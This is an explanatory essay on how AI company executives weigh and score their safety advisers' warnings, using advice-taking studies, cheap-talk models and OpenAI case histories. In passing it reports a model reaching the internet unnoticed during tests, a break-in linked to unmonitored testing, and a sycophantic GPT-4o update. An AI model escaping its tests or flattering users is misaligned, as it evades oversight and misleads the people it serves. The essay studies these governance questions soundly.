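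The average weight varied with how the experimenters described the adviser. It was 0.32 when the description suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral, and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. At Tarn, the lowest of these weights gives 1.9 per cent and the highest 2.7, so the way someone introduces the head of safety could decide whether the company releases the model. Once the researchers had accounted for other factors, only the description made a difference. They couldn't include the real accuracy of the advice in that analysis because too few studies had reported it. Most participants had only a description of the adviser and no record of past forecasts.

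The true average may be lower than 0.39, because Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished. Earlier research usually put the average near 0.3, which would bring Tarn to 1.85 per cent and lead to a release. Researchers also normally count someone who moves away from the advice as having ignored it, which raises the average a little. In 111 of the 129 samples, participants dealt with their advisers through a computer, and probably few had as much at stake as an executive with a launch date. The analysis also did not cover choices between courses of action, such as releasing a model or waiting.

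An average can also hide large differences between people. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites a warning by the psychologists Soll and Larrick that participants may be using a mixture of strategies. If 39 out of 100 chief executives adopted the adviser's figure and 61 ignored it, the average weight given to the advice would be 0.39. Their average estimate would favour waiting, but 61 of them would release the model.

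People may favour their own estimates because they start from them and don't adjust far enough, or because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes both explanations. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* found that people discounted advice when they were confident in their first decision and had little trust in the advice.

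### When favouring your own estimate is reasonable

Bailey and colleagues treat a weight of 0.5 as the rational benchmark, because averaging two imperfect estimates usually reduces the error. This assumes that the two people are about equally well informed. If their errors are independent and neither leans in a particular direction, the best weight for the adviser is

(leader's error)² ÷ [(leader's error)² + (adviser's error)²]

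where "error" means the typical size of each person's mistakes. If the two errors are equal, the weight is a half. It drops below one third, where Tarn's verdict changes, only if the adviser's typical error is more than about 1.4 times the leader's. The chief executive doesn't have to be infallible to overrule the head of safety, but she does have to be clearly better informed than he is about the chance of an attack. He has spent weeks testing the model, so she needs a specific reason to think so.

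Private information can be such a reason. Perhaps she is negotiating a deal that would restrict Tarn 6 to a dozen banks, and he has assumed that anyone could buy it. She should tell him and ask for a new estimate. If he lowers it to 1 per cent, she no longer needs to overrule him. If he says he had already allowed for the deal, she can't use it to reduce his estimate again. Her case for overruling him is better if she can't tell him, for example because the other side has insisted on secrecy, though she could still tell a board member who has promised to keep the secret.

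A leader's belief that she is better informed than her adviser is poor evidence that she is. People know their own reasons more fully than an adviser's, so even a chief executive with no private information would tend to feel that she understood the question better. One way to check is to ask her to write down the adviser's reasons and see whether he accepts her account.

### Advisers who exaggerate

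So far the head of safety has reported what he believes. But suppose he is more cautious than the chief executive and would prefer to wait even if the probability were 1 per cent. If he believes it is 1 per cent, saying so wouldn't persuade her to wait, so he is tempted to say 5. She knows this and adjusts his estimates downward.

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) model an adviser who knows something that a decision-maker doesn't and sends her a message she can't check. They show that he reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The closer his preferences are to hers, the more she can learn from his message.

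Suppose a model's danger lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The chief executive wants the strength of the safeguards to match the danger. The head of safety wants them 0.1 stronger, and dislikes overshooting that level as much as undershooting it. If the chief executive believed his exact figures, he would add 0.1 to each. She would learn to subtract 0.1, and he would then have a reason to add more, so his exact figures would stop being informative.

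The expert can still send two credible messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The leader responds to each with safeguards at the midpoint of the range, 0.15 for the first and 0.65 for the second. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the expert wants safeguards of 0.4, which is equally far from both. He prefers 0.15 when the danger is lower than that and 0.65 when it is higher, so he has no reason to lie. If he wanted safeguards only 0.01 stronger than she did, he could distinguish as many as seven ranges of danger. If he wanted them 0.25 stronger or more, she could learn nothing from him.

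The range at the dangerous end is the wider of the two. The head of safety can't convince the chief executive that the danger is 0.95 rather than 0.5, because he would want to claim the higher figure in both cases. His reputation for caution hurts him most when he has a serious danger to report.

In laboratory versions of this game, people communicate better than the theory predicts. Minozzi and Woon (2019) found behaviour consistent with advisers exaggerating in a simple way and decision-makers correcting for it. Adding a second adviser did not improve decisions, whether or not the two leaned the same way. Tarn might therefore gain little by asking the head of product to argue against the head of safety.

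This correction is unfair to an adviser who doesn't exaggerate. If the head of safety believes the risk is 5 per cent and says so, but the chief executive assumes he has doubled his estimate, she will treat it as 2.5. Averaging that with her own 0.5 gives 1.5 per cent, and she releases the model. Next time he may well say 10. They can partly avoid this by relying on evidence she can check, such as a test whose pass mark they both agreed beforehand. She could also ask him for the probability separately from his recommendation, although he may still adjust the number if he knows how she will use it.

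If a leader investigates the danger herself, her adviser may tell her less, which would offset some of what she learns. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) extended Sobel and Crawford's model to a decision-maker with some information of her own, and showed that this can make the adviser's messages less informative.

The leader could instead let the expert decide, which would remove his reason to exaggerate but replace her preferences with his. Deimen and Szalay (2017) studied an expert who chooses what to find out. An expert who will make the decision himself learns whatever helps him pick the option he prefers. But if he has to persuade the leader, he knows she will discount advice based on that kind of research. The researchers identified conditions in which he therefore gathers information equally useful to both of them, and in which asking for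 his advice works better than handing over the decision. For example, a head of safety who has to persuade the chief executive might find out what a delay would cost.

### Formal and real authority

An adviser without the right to decide can still control many decisions. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". In their model, a superior who has learned enough about the options picks the one she prefers, even if her subordinate recommends another. If she hasn't, she approves his proposal for fear of choosing something worse. He then has real authority, even though she could have refused.

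This suggests that overruling has a drawback the Tarn calculation leaves out. The subordinate's research affects the outcome only when his superior doesn't already know what she wants. If the chief executive investigates 60 per cent of decisions thoroughly enough to make up her own mind, the head of safety's work can settle at most 40 per cent of them. If she investigates only 20 per cent, his work can settle up to 80 per cent, so he has twice as much reason to do it well. Aghion and Tirole also found that when the two want very different things, the subordinate may tell his superior less, because he worries about what she will do once she is well informed. A leader who overrules her safety team this year may therefore get a less informative report from it next year.

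A leader can limit the damage by developing a reputation for intervening only in important matters. But releasing a major model is among the most important decisions a company makes, so safety advisers can expect the chief executive to get involved in the cases they care about most.

Decisions about releasing AI also differ from Aghion and Tirole's model, in which an uninformed superior does nothing unless her subordinate proposes something. At an AI company, the product team has usually proposed a release before the safety team reports. If the chief executive is too busy to study the evidence and approves the proposal in front of her, the company releases the AI model. Aghion and Tirole list urgency among the things that give subordinates real authority, because it leaves the superior little time to investigate. But when OpenAI tested GPT-4o in a single week, the urgency seems to have helped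 the people who wanted to launch.

### What each side sees and what each stands to lose

A chief executive can reply that risk is only part of the decision. The head of safety's expertise covers the 5 per cent probability and perhaps the $10 billion loss, but not the benefits. Suppose Tarn 6 is also unusually good at finding flaws in hospital software, and is worth $400 million to its users beyond what they pay. The total gain is then $600 million, so release is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is below 6 per cent. She could accept his estimate of 5 per cent and still be right to overrule his recommendation.

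She may also know that a rival is about to sell an equally capable model, in which case releasing Tarn 6 would add less to the probability of an attack. The head of safety may have estimated the chance that somebody misuses Tarn 6, when he should have estimated how much its release would raise the chance of an attack. Tarn may also have legal duties that he doesn't know about, such as a contract to fix a security problem by a date it can meet only by releasing Tarn 6.

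Advisers also have reasons to be too cautious. A head of safety who approves a model that later contributes to a disaster will be blamed for it, but if he delays a model that would have been harmless, nobody will find out. Suppose he dreads blame for a disaster 100 times as much as blame for a needless delay. He will then recommend waiting whenever the probability of a disaster is above about 1 per cent. If it is between 1 and 2 per cent, where releasing the model is better on average, the chief executive would be right to overrule him.

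The people outside the company have a strong case too. Suppose Tarn could pay at most $2 billion in damages before going bankrupt. An attack would then cost its shareholders $2 billion instead of $10 billion, and releasing the model would be worthwhile for them as long as the probability of an attack was below 10 per cent. They come out ahead even on the head of safety's estimate, because other people bear the remaining $8 billion. The chief executive probably owns shares, and her reputation depends on successful launches. This can affect her judgement even if she is honest. If she would release the model even at 5 per cent, she has little reason to check whether her estimate of 0.5 per cent is right.

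Her interests also distort her view of the benefits, since the estimate that Tarn 6 will save hospitals $400 million is her own. The calculation also assumes that a large enough gain to some people can justify a risk to others who never agreed to it. Many people would accept that when the risk is of damaged computers, but not when it is of deaths.

The chief executive should be especially slow to replace the adviser's estimate of the danger with her own, because her incentives push her towards a low figure. She may well know more than he does about the benefits, and if she states her reasoning openly, hospitals and other customers can say whether it is true. She should also ask what she would decide if Tarn had to pay the full $10 billion. If she would wait in that case, she is relying on other people to bear the loss.

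### When several companies decide separately

Even if each leader handles her own adviser well, the chance that at least one of them makes a mistake grows with the number of companies. Suppose five companies each have a similar dangerous model, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. That leaves a 41 per cent chance that at least one releases its model by mistake, and for some dangers one release is enough to cause the harm.

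Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If each of N agents has a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that somebody makes it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The problem arises even if every company cares only about the common good and their errors average out to zero, because the most optimistic one acts. To bring the combined chance back down to 10 per cent, each of the five companies would have to cut its chance of error to about 2 per cent.

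The 41 per cent figure holds only if the companies' errors are independent, but AI companies use similar tests and read the same research. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 10 per cent. The real figure is probably in between, and depends on how independently the companies' safety teams reach their judgements.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each agent should ask what it would believe if it learned it was the most optimistic. In their simplest model, a single agent should act whenever the benefits appear to exceed the harms, but when four agents could each act alone, each should act only if the apparent net benefit is larger than the typical error in its estimate. A chief executive who wants to overrule her head of safety should therefore take notice if several competitors have finished similar AI systems and held them back. She should give this less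 weight if they are merely short of computing power.

The companies could also share their evidence or vote. If the five voted and accepted the majority's decision, a wrong decision would require at least three of them to be wrong. The chance of that is under 1 per cent if their errors are independent. However, competitors who agree on release dates might breach competition law, and it isn't obvious who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act excludes anyone who thought the project a bad idea and never developed the ability. In AI, that would exclude a company that had decided against building such models. They also mention the argument for including everyone the decision affects.

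Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disagreed. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. They also accept that acting alone may have done some good in the past, when people deferred too much to authority. That concession gives little support to an AI executive who sees herself as a maverick, since companies racing to release models don't seem to defer too much to authority.

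The same arithmetic is an argument against giving every adviser a veto. If five advisers could each block a release, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model, together they would block 41 per cent of safe models. Someone needs the power to overrule a mistaken objection. A chief executive has a much stronger case for overruling one adviser when the other four approve than for overruling all five, unless the objector is the only adviser who understands cyberattacks.

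## How does an adviser's record of forecasts affect their influence?

In experiments, people follow an adviser more closely once they have seen that the adviser is accurate, and they are slow to forgive mistakes. When they can't see how accurate an adviser has been, they go by how confident the adviser sounds, and sometimes by whether the adviser agrees with them. Leaders of AI companies mostly can't see how accurate their safety advisers are, because the disasters those advisers warn about are rare and a company that heeds a warning may never learn whether it was right. None of the experiments took place inside an AI company, so they can only suggest what happens there.

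### Losing a reputation and regaining it

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. People formed an opinion of an adviser quickly, and a good reputation seemed easier to lose than to gain. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes how Yaniv and Kleinberger tested this. Some participants first received accurate advice and others inaccurate advice, and then both groups received advice of middling quality. The first group reduced the weight it gave to the advice by more than the second group increased it.

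The later paper also reports its own experiment, in which 89 people judged what share of a moving display was blue. They then saw a computer's recommended answer, revised their estimate, and learned the true figure. The recommendations were within 1.5 percentage points of the truth at first, could be off by as much as 10 points for 20 trials in the middle, and then became accurate again. The average weight of advice (0 for ignoring the adviser, 1 for adopting the adviser's figure) fell from 0.57 to 0.32, then recovered only to 0.46.

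At the invented company Tarn, the chief executive puts the added chance of an attack at 0.5 per cent and her head of safety puts it at 5 per cent. She should delay the release if her final estimate is above 2 per cent. If she gives his estimate a weight of 0.57, her final estimate is 3.1 per cent and she waits. If the weight falls to 0.32, it is 1.9 per cent and she goes ahead. If the weight then recovers to 0.46, it is 2.6 per cent and she waits, so in this case he would regain enough trust to change the decision, though not all that he had lost.

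Practice could explain part of the incomplete recovery, because participants' own first guesses had improved by the end and they needed the computer less. But their lingering distrust also made their revised answers less accurate. Those answers were wrong by an average of 1.79 points in the last phase, compared with 1.58 in the first, even though the computer was just as accurate.

It can still be reasonable to react more strongly to an error than to a success. Suppose a good adviser makes a large error 2 per cent of the time and a poor one 40 per cent of the time. One large error multiplies the odds that the adviser is poor by 20. One accurate forecast multiplies the odds that he is good by only about 1.6, since poor advisers are often right too. He would therefore need about six accurate forecasts to make up for the error, which would take a safety adviser about six years if only one of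 his forecasts could be checked each year.

What people say about an adviser may also differ from how they use the advice. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, people worked with an AI adviser that made mistakes. Once the mistakes stopped, their performance recovered and they reported relying on the adviser as much as before, but they still said they trusted it less. A chief executive who complains about her safety team might be following its advice more than she realises.

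### Confidence after a mistake

An adviser without a record can try to gain influence by sounding certain, but he risks being found wrong. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on this. In one, as described by the British Psychological Society, people read two witnesses' testimony about a car accident and at first believed the confident witness more. After learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible.

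In two further experiments by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, participants chose which of two opposing witnesses to believe. They favoured well-calibrated witnesses, who were confident when they were right and hesitant when they were wrong. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained their choices.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested whether this is also true of advisers, not just witnesses. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Each participant had one fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen the whole body. The adviser expressed either high confidence (95 per cent on average) or low confidence (30 per cent), and was either right or wrong about all of the first five photographs. Participants learned the true weight each time.

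Confident advisers who were wrong got the lowest credibility ratings, averaging 2.23, against 2.84 for hesitant advisers who were equally wrong. Among accurate advisers, the confident ones scored slightly higher, 4.00 against 3.67. But confidence made no clear difference to how far people moved their estimates. They gave accurate advisers a weight of 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54. The full-body pictures may explain why people still gave so much weight to advisers who had just been wrong five times in a row.

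### When the record is hidden

In a second experiment, with 377 people, Sah and colleagues varied whether participants could see the adviser's results. One group saw them for free, another never saw them, and a third could buy them for one lottery ticket per photograph. A perfect guess earned two tickets. The table shows the average weight of advice.

| Results of past advice | Accurate adviser | Inaccurate adviser | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
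|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Hidden | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | No clear difference | No clear difference | 0.77 | 0.54 |

When the results were free, advisers' accuracy affected their influence, and the small advantage for confident advisers could have been due to chance. When the results were hidden, people followed confident advisers almost completely, whether or not those advisers were accurate.

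Only 44 per cent of the people who could buy the results ever did. Among those with a confident adviser, 35 per cent bought at least once, compared with 53 per cent of those with a hesitant one. People who never bought gave confident advisers twice the weight they gave hesitant ones (0.83 and 0.42), while buyers gave both similar weight. Because people chose whether to buy, the buyers may have been more careful to begin with. Even so, an executive with little time may be least likely to check a confident adviser's record, even though that is where checking is most needed.

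An honest safety adviser is at a disadvantage to a head of product. The evidence about a model's safety is usually ambiguous, so the adviser should sound unsure, while the head of product can promise with conviction that customers will love the model. Her sales forecasts are also proved right or wrong within months. If they are good, she earns a reputation that may help her in an argument about bioweapons, where sales forecasts have little relevance.

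Advisers also gain influence by agreeing with the person they advise. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, ran nine online experiments with 360 people, who got to know two computerised advisers and then chose which one to hear from. In one pair of experiments, the participants dated historical events. One adviser's answers were on average about four years from the correct date, and the other's were about four years from the participant's own guess. Participants who had seen the correct answers chose the accurate adviser 83 per cent of the time. Those who hadn't were evenly divided overall, and some always chose the adviser who agreed with them.

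In other experiments, the two advisers were about equally accurate, but one agreed with the participant more often. Without feedback, participants chose the adviser who agreed more often 61 per cent of the time in a dot-counting task and 63 per cent of the time in a task about dates. With feedback, the figure for the dates task was 52 per cent, though this difference could be due to chance.

How often an adviser agrees with a leader gives some indication of the adviser's accuracy. If a leader is right 71 per cent of the time and her adviser 80 per cent, and their errors are independent, they will agree in 62.6 per cent of cases (0.71 × 0.80 + 0.29 × 0.20). An adviser who is right only 60 per cent of the time will agree with her in 54.2 per cent. People who had worked with two such advisers, for 60 dot-counting trials each, chose the more accurate one 57 per cent of the time. A chief executive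 who makes four major release decisions a year would take decades to notice such a small difference in agreement.

The reasoning also fails if the adviser and the chief executive make the same mistakes. Leaders tend to appoint people who think as they do, and OpenAI's leadership appoints the company's Safety Advisory Group. An adviser who shares the chief executive's blind spots will seem reliable to her until events test their judgment.

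An adviser who disagrees strongly may have less influence. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that people gave less weight to advice the further it was from their own first opinion, and that those who knew more about the subject discounted advice more. In its first study, 30 students dated historical events without learning the answers, and gave other students' estimates an average weight of 0.27. But when people judged blue displays and saw the correct answer after every trial, most didn't treat distant advice differently from close advice. Regular feedback may make people less likely to discount estimates far from their own.

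The meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues is somewhat encouraging for safety advisers. When participants had no indication of how good the adviser was, they moved 35 per cent of the way towards the advice on questions with a definite answer, but 55 per cent on subjective or uncertain questions such as stock forecasts. The danger of a new AI model is an uncertain question, though an executive with a launch date to meet may not feel uncertain about it.

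### False alarms

A safety adviser is most likely to get a bad reputation by giving warnings that don't come true. Tornado forecasters have the same problem on a much larger scale. The economists Simmons and Sutter found that, other things being equal, American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. Residents had probably stopped taking shelter, although casualty figures don't show what they were thinking.

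The psychologists LeClerc and Joslyn tested how false alarms affect people's decisions. Participants used a temperature forecast and a recommendation to decide whether to salt a town's roads. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, and reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of freezing led them to follow the recommendations more often and make better decisions.

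These results suggest that an adviser shouldn't worry much about an occasional false alarm, but should avoid repeated bare warnings. The comparison with AI is loose, because a town may get several tornado warnings a year and residents can easily see afterwards whether each one was right. Tarn's head of safety would also have a far higher rate of false alarms than any weather service. If he recommends a delay whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 2 per cent, no attack will follow most of his warnings, even if all his estimates are exactly right.

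Advisers who know their reputation is at stake may change what they report. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, analysed an expert who wants to seem well informed to people who judge him by comparing his report with what later happens. He typically doesn't want to report truthfully what he has observed, and people can learn only part of what he knows, even if he knows how accurate he is.

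Suppose 1 in 100 models is dangerous, and the head of safety's reading of the evidence is right 80 per cent of the time. When the evidence points to danger, the chance that the model is dangerous is still only about 4 per cent, because dangerous models are so rare. If he must call it either "dangerous" or "safe", and cares only about looking accurate, he will call it safe and be right 96 times out of 100. But Tarn should wait when the chance of danger is as low as 2 per cent, so the chief executive has lost a warning she needed because she rewards him for being right. In this example he would report his reading honestly only if between 20 and 80 per cent of models were dangerous.

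An adviser might also withhold advice to protect his credibility. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) set up a joint venture in which one participant knew more than the others about the likely returns and could recommend that everyone invest. The better-informed participants sometimes held back advice that might have been profitable, so that they would still be believed later. A head of safety might similarly not mention a small danger so that the chief executive will believe him about a large one. That could be sensible for him, but she would then wrongly take his silence as reassurance.

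### The leader's own record

Executives also judge their own past decisions, which tend to look good because disasters are rare. Suppose Tarn's chief executive overrules the head of safety on five releases, each of which has a 5 per cent chance of leading to an attack, as he estimated. The chance that none of the five leads to an attack is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent, so she will probably appear to have been right every time.

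The five quiet releases should hardly change her mind. If she initially thought his figure of 5 per cent and her figure of 0.5 per cent were equally likely to be correct, she should now put the chance that hers is correct at about 56 per cent. Even after 20 quiet releases, she should put it at only 72 per cent. But a single attack would raise the chance that his figure is correct from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent.

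Leaders are likely to conclude more than this from a release without incident because of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew at the time. A chief executive who skips a test looks decisive if nothing goes wrong and reckless if a disaster follows. Outcome bias can also be unfair to leaders. If Tarn releases a model after every adviser has approved it on good evidence, and an attack follows anyway, people will assume she ignored a warning and look for it.

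Dillon and Tinsley, who study how organisations learn from near misses, found that people often read them as successes. Near misses ought to correct a leader's overconfidence instead, since they show that something can go wrong before anyone is hurt. Participants in the research judged the manager of an unmanned space mission, who made the same decisions in every case. They rated the manager about as well when the mission escaped a serious problem by luck as when it simply succeeded, and better than when it failed. People who knew about earlier near misses also chose riskier options.

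OpenAI could have taken GPT-4o's pass in its hurried 2024 tests as proof that a week of testing was enough, or as a lucky escape. Executives also can't learn from a near miss that nobody noticed. Until OpenAI reviewed its records in September 2026, any test in which a model had reached the internet unnoticed would have looked like a success.

Advisers sometimes gain influence when a leader overrules them and the result is bad. In 2025, OpenAI set aside testers' unease about a GPT-4o update, which proved sycophantic. It then promised to give more weight to such testers. But one failure doesn't show how reliable their unease is, because testers may also have felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless.

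### GPT-2 and the argument over what it showed

The best-known case of an AI company heeding a warning about its own model is OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, an early predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full model and the source code because people might misuse them, but let a few news outlets try a demonstration version. GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs, but after that its text often stopped making sense.

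Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that many academic researchers called the fears overblown or disingenuous, and some suspected a publicity stunt. One AI publication wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model. OpenAI released a partial version and, months later, the full model.

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI largely sided with the critics, saying it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution relative to [its] apparent power". It attributed this to a belief, common among its safety and policy staff at the time, that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden leap, which would mean the company had to practise on weak systems. By 2025 it expected gradual progress, with companies releasing models, watching how people use them and improving the safeguards.

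Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had been closely involved in the GPT-2 decision. He praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting the history of that decision. He said that nobody had based it on a sudden leap, and that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which was "100% consistent" with its current approach. He added that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution. He was most worried that the post set a burden of proof under which concerns were alarmist, and the company should "just keep shipping", unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

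OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Brundage was defending his past advice and OpenAI was defending how it now releases models.

They were arguing about two separate questions. The first is whether the danger was real. If it had been large, the full release should have led to serious misuse, and OpenAI came to regard its fears as overblown. This is evidence against the warning, but it isn't decisive, because the months of delay also gave other people time to prepare. The second question is whether waiting was a good decision, which it could have been even if the fears were mistaken. OpenAI knew less in February 2019 than it did later, and delaying a model with modest abilities by some months probably did little harm. Judging the decision by the lack of serious misuse afterward would be outcome bias, this time against caution.

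OpenAI's explanation attributed the caution over GPT-2 to what safety and policy staff believed, which turned one disputed forecast into a reason to doubt a whole group of advisers. A safety researcher hired in 2025 could be seen as prone to exaggeration before making any forecasts. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, thought the post read as though OpenAI was preparing to justify future departures from its earlier safety standards.

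Trager also questioned whether the new approach, gradual release, suited OpenAI. He said it works best when each version differs only slightly from the last, and that some of OpenAI's systems might differ a great deal. Large differences between systems also make the record of past warnings less useful. An executive can learn something from the GPT-2 case about how OpenAI's staff judged a weak text generator in 2019, but very little about how well their successors judge a model that can break into computer systems.

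### Influence after the incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face break-in in 2026 should have improved the standing of OpenAI's safety staff, since it confirmed two employees' warning about unmonitored tests. OpenAI afterwards paused some training, gave some staff the power to stop work when a monitor raised an alarm, and extended its monitoring much as the two employees seem to have wanted. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns.

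But the head of safety left in July, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers the same year, and in November some employees still thought executives didn't grasp how serious the dangers were.

Departures are an unreliable measure of influence, because safety staff had been leaving OpenAI long before these incidents. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance there, told Fortune in 2024 that nearly half of the employees focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. Nolan reported that about half a dozen sources had told the magazine that OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team, which worked on those risks, the 20 per cent of computing power it had promised. People may leave because nobody listens to them or because they have found a better job. A company can also lose respected advisers while giving more power to those who remain.

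The pauses are better evidence, since they delayed OpenAI's work, but they still don't show that executives now trust their advisers' forecasts more. After the break-in, the models were obviously dangerous to test, and the company was also facing critics and government officials. Executives who had learned nothing about the two employees' judgement might have ordered the same pause. Stronger evidence would be OpenAI accepting a long and expensive delay on its safety team's word when nothing had recently gone wrong.

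No published study seems to measure how an adviser's record changes their influence inside an AI company. A company could run one cheaply by having its chief executive write down her own estimate of a new model's risk before reading the safety team's report, and a revised estimate afterwards. Over several years, the company could see whether she moved further towards the team's estimate after the team had been right, and less after she had approved a release against its advice and nothing had gone wrong.

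## How can warnings of rare disasters be scored fairly?

A company can score its safety adviser's forecasts with formulas that meteorologists have used for decades. But disasters are so rare that judging the adviser on them alone would take decades, and a forecast can't be scored if the company heeds it. A fairer record would include smaller predictions that can be checked within months, such as the results of safety tests.

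### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Suppose two forecasters each judge the same ten events, and one of the events happens. The first forecaster said 10 per cent every time and the second said 1 per cent. A Brier score is the average of the squared gaps between each forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. The first forecaster has nine gaps of 0.1 and one of 0.9, which gives (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) ÷ 10, or 0.090. The second scores 0.098.

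The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is the average of the natural logarithms of those probabilities, with the sign reversed so that lower is again better. It separates the two forecasters much more clearly.

| Forecast for each of the ten events | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.470 |
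| 0.1% | 0.100 | 0.692 |
| 0% | 0.100 | Infinite |

Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters can expect to do best by stating the probability they believe. MacKay (2025) warns in *Who has the best probabilities?* that a prize for the top scorer, or a bonus for passing some mark, destroys this property. While leading his mathematics department's World Cup tournament with a few games left, he began giving more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, to protect his lead.

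To score well, a forecaster must also give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. The forecaster who said 10 per cent every time was perfectly calibrated, since one event in ten happened, but gave no indication of which one it would be. Someone who said 40 per cent for that event and 5 per cent for each of the other nine would have a Brier score of 0.038.

The choice of scoring rule can decide which forecaster of a rare disaster looks better. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) shows that, on average, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. In the dispute at the invented company Tarn, the head of safety put the chance of an attack at 5 per cent and the chief executive put it at 0.5 per cent. Suppose the true chance is 2 per cent. The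 chief executive does better on the Brier score because she missed by 1.5 percentage points and the head of safety missed by 3. On the logarithmic score the head of safety does slightly better, because his figure was wrong by a factor of 2.5 and hers by a factor of 4.

When a decision changes at low probabilities, the ratio between two forecasts matters more than the difference in percentage points. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a major hurricane, which may not be worth preparing for at 0.1 per cent but could justify serious preparations at 1 per cent and an evacuation at 10 per cent. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends logarithmic scores for the same reason. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) notes that some critics dislike the heavy penalty for giving zero probability to something that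 then happens, but an adviser can avoid this penalty by never giving a probability of zero.

Some people want a score that penalizes a missed disaster more than a false alarm. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock would rather have forecasters give their honest probabilities and let decision-makers add the caution. In practice, the logarithmic score already penalizes a missed disaster more. Tarn's head of safety loses about 0.05 points relative to the chief executive with each release that passes without an attack, but he would gain 2.3 from a single attack, enough to offset about 50 such releases.

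### Too few disasters

An adviser who always estimates the risk correctly will still give many false alarms, and can lose influence as a result. If he objects whenever the risk is 5 per cent, on average no disaster will follow 19 out of 20 objections, even if the company ignores every one.

Gathering enough evidence to score such warnings takes a very long time. Suppose one adviser puts the annual risk of a disaster at 5 per cent and another puts it at 1 per cent. A quiet year, meaning one without a disaster, is slightly more likely if the lower figure is right, by a factor of 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04. That factor compounds each year, so the evidence would favour 1 per cent by 20 to 1 only after about 73 quiet years. The company would have replaced its models, safeguards and advisers long before then. Even if the true risk is 1 per cent, the chance of going 73 years without a disaster is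 only 48 per cent. A single disaster would favour the higher figure by 5 to 1, cancelling the evidence from about 39 quiet years.

Earthquake researchers have far more data and still have this problem. Serafini and colleagues consider 10,000 cells on a map, with one forecaster giving each cell a 0.1 per cent chance of an earthquake and a rival giving a third of that. The data favour the higher forecast only if more than 12 cells have an earthquake, and the lower one only if fewer than 2 do. If the higher forecast is exactly right, about 10 cells will have an earthquake, so there is only about a 1 in 5 chance that the data will favour it. Serafini and colleagues treat "no preference" as a valid result, and a company comparing its advisers should too.

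Luck matters even when the events are common. MacKay won his 64-match World Cup tournament by 0.002 on the Brier score. By his own rule of thumb, he needed a margin of about 0.02 to be fairly sure he was the best forecaster, so he concluded that he had probably been lucky. By the same method, Tarn's head of safety would need about 375 releases for his Brier score to be clearly better than the chief executive's, assuming his 5 per cent is exactly right. That would take more than 90 years at four major releases a year.

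People often make the problem worse by looking up old forecasts only after a catastrophe. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) points out that "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy" under those conditions. Suppose one of 20 releases leads to an attack. An adviser who said 50 per cent every time would look prescient, and one who said 5 per cent would look complacent. But over all 20 releases, their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.25 and 0.048, so the second adviser forecast far more accurately. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters who expect this treatment have a reason to exaggerate, because nobody will check their forecasts if no disaster follows. A company therefore has to record every forecast when the adviser makes it, including those for models the adviser was happy to release.

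### When the company takes the advice

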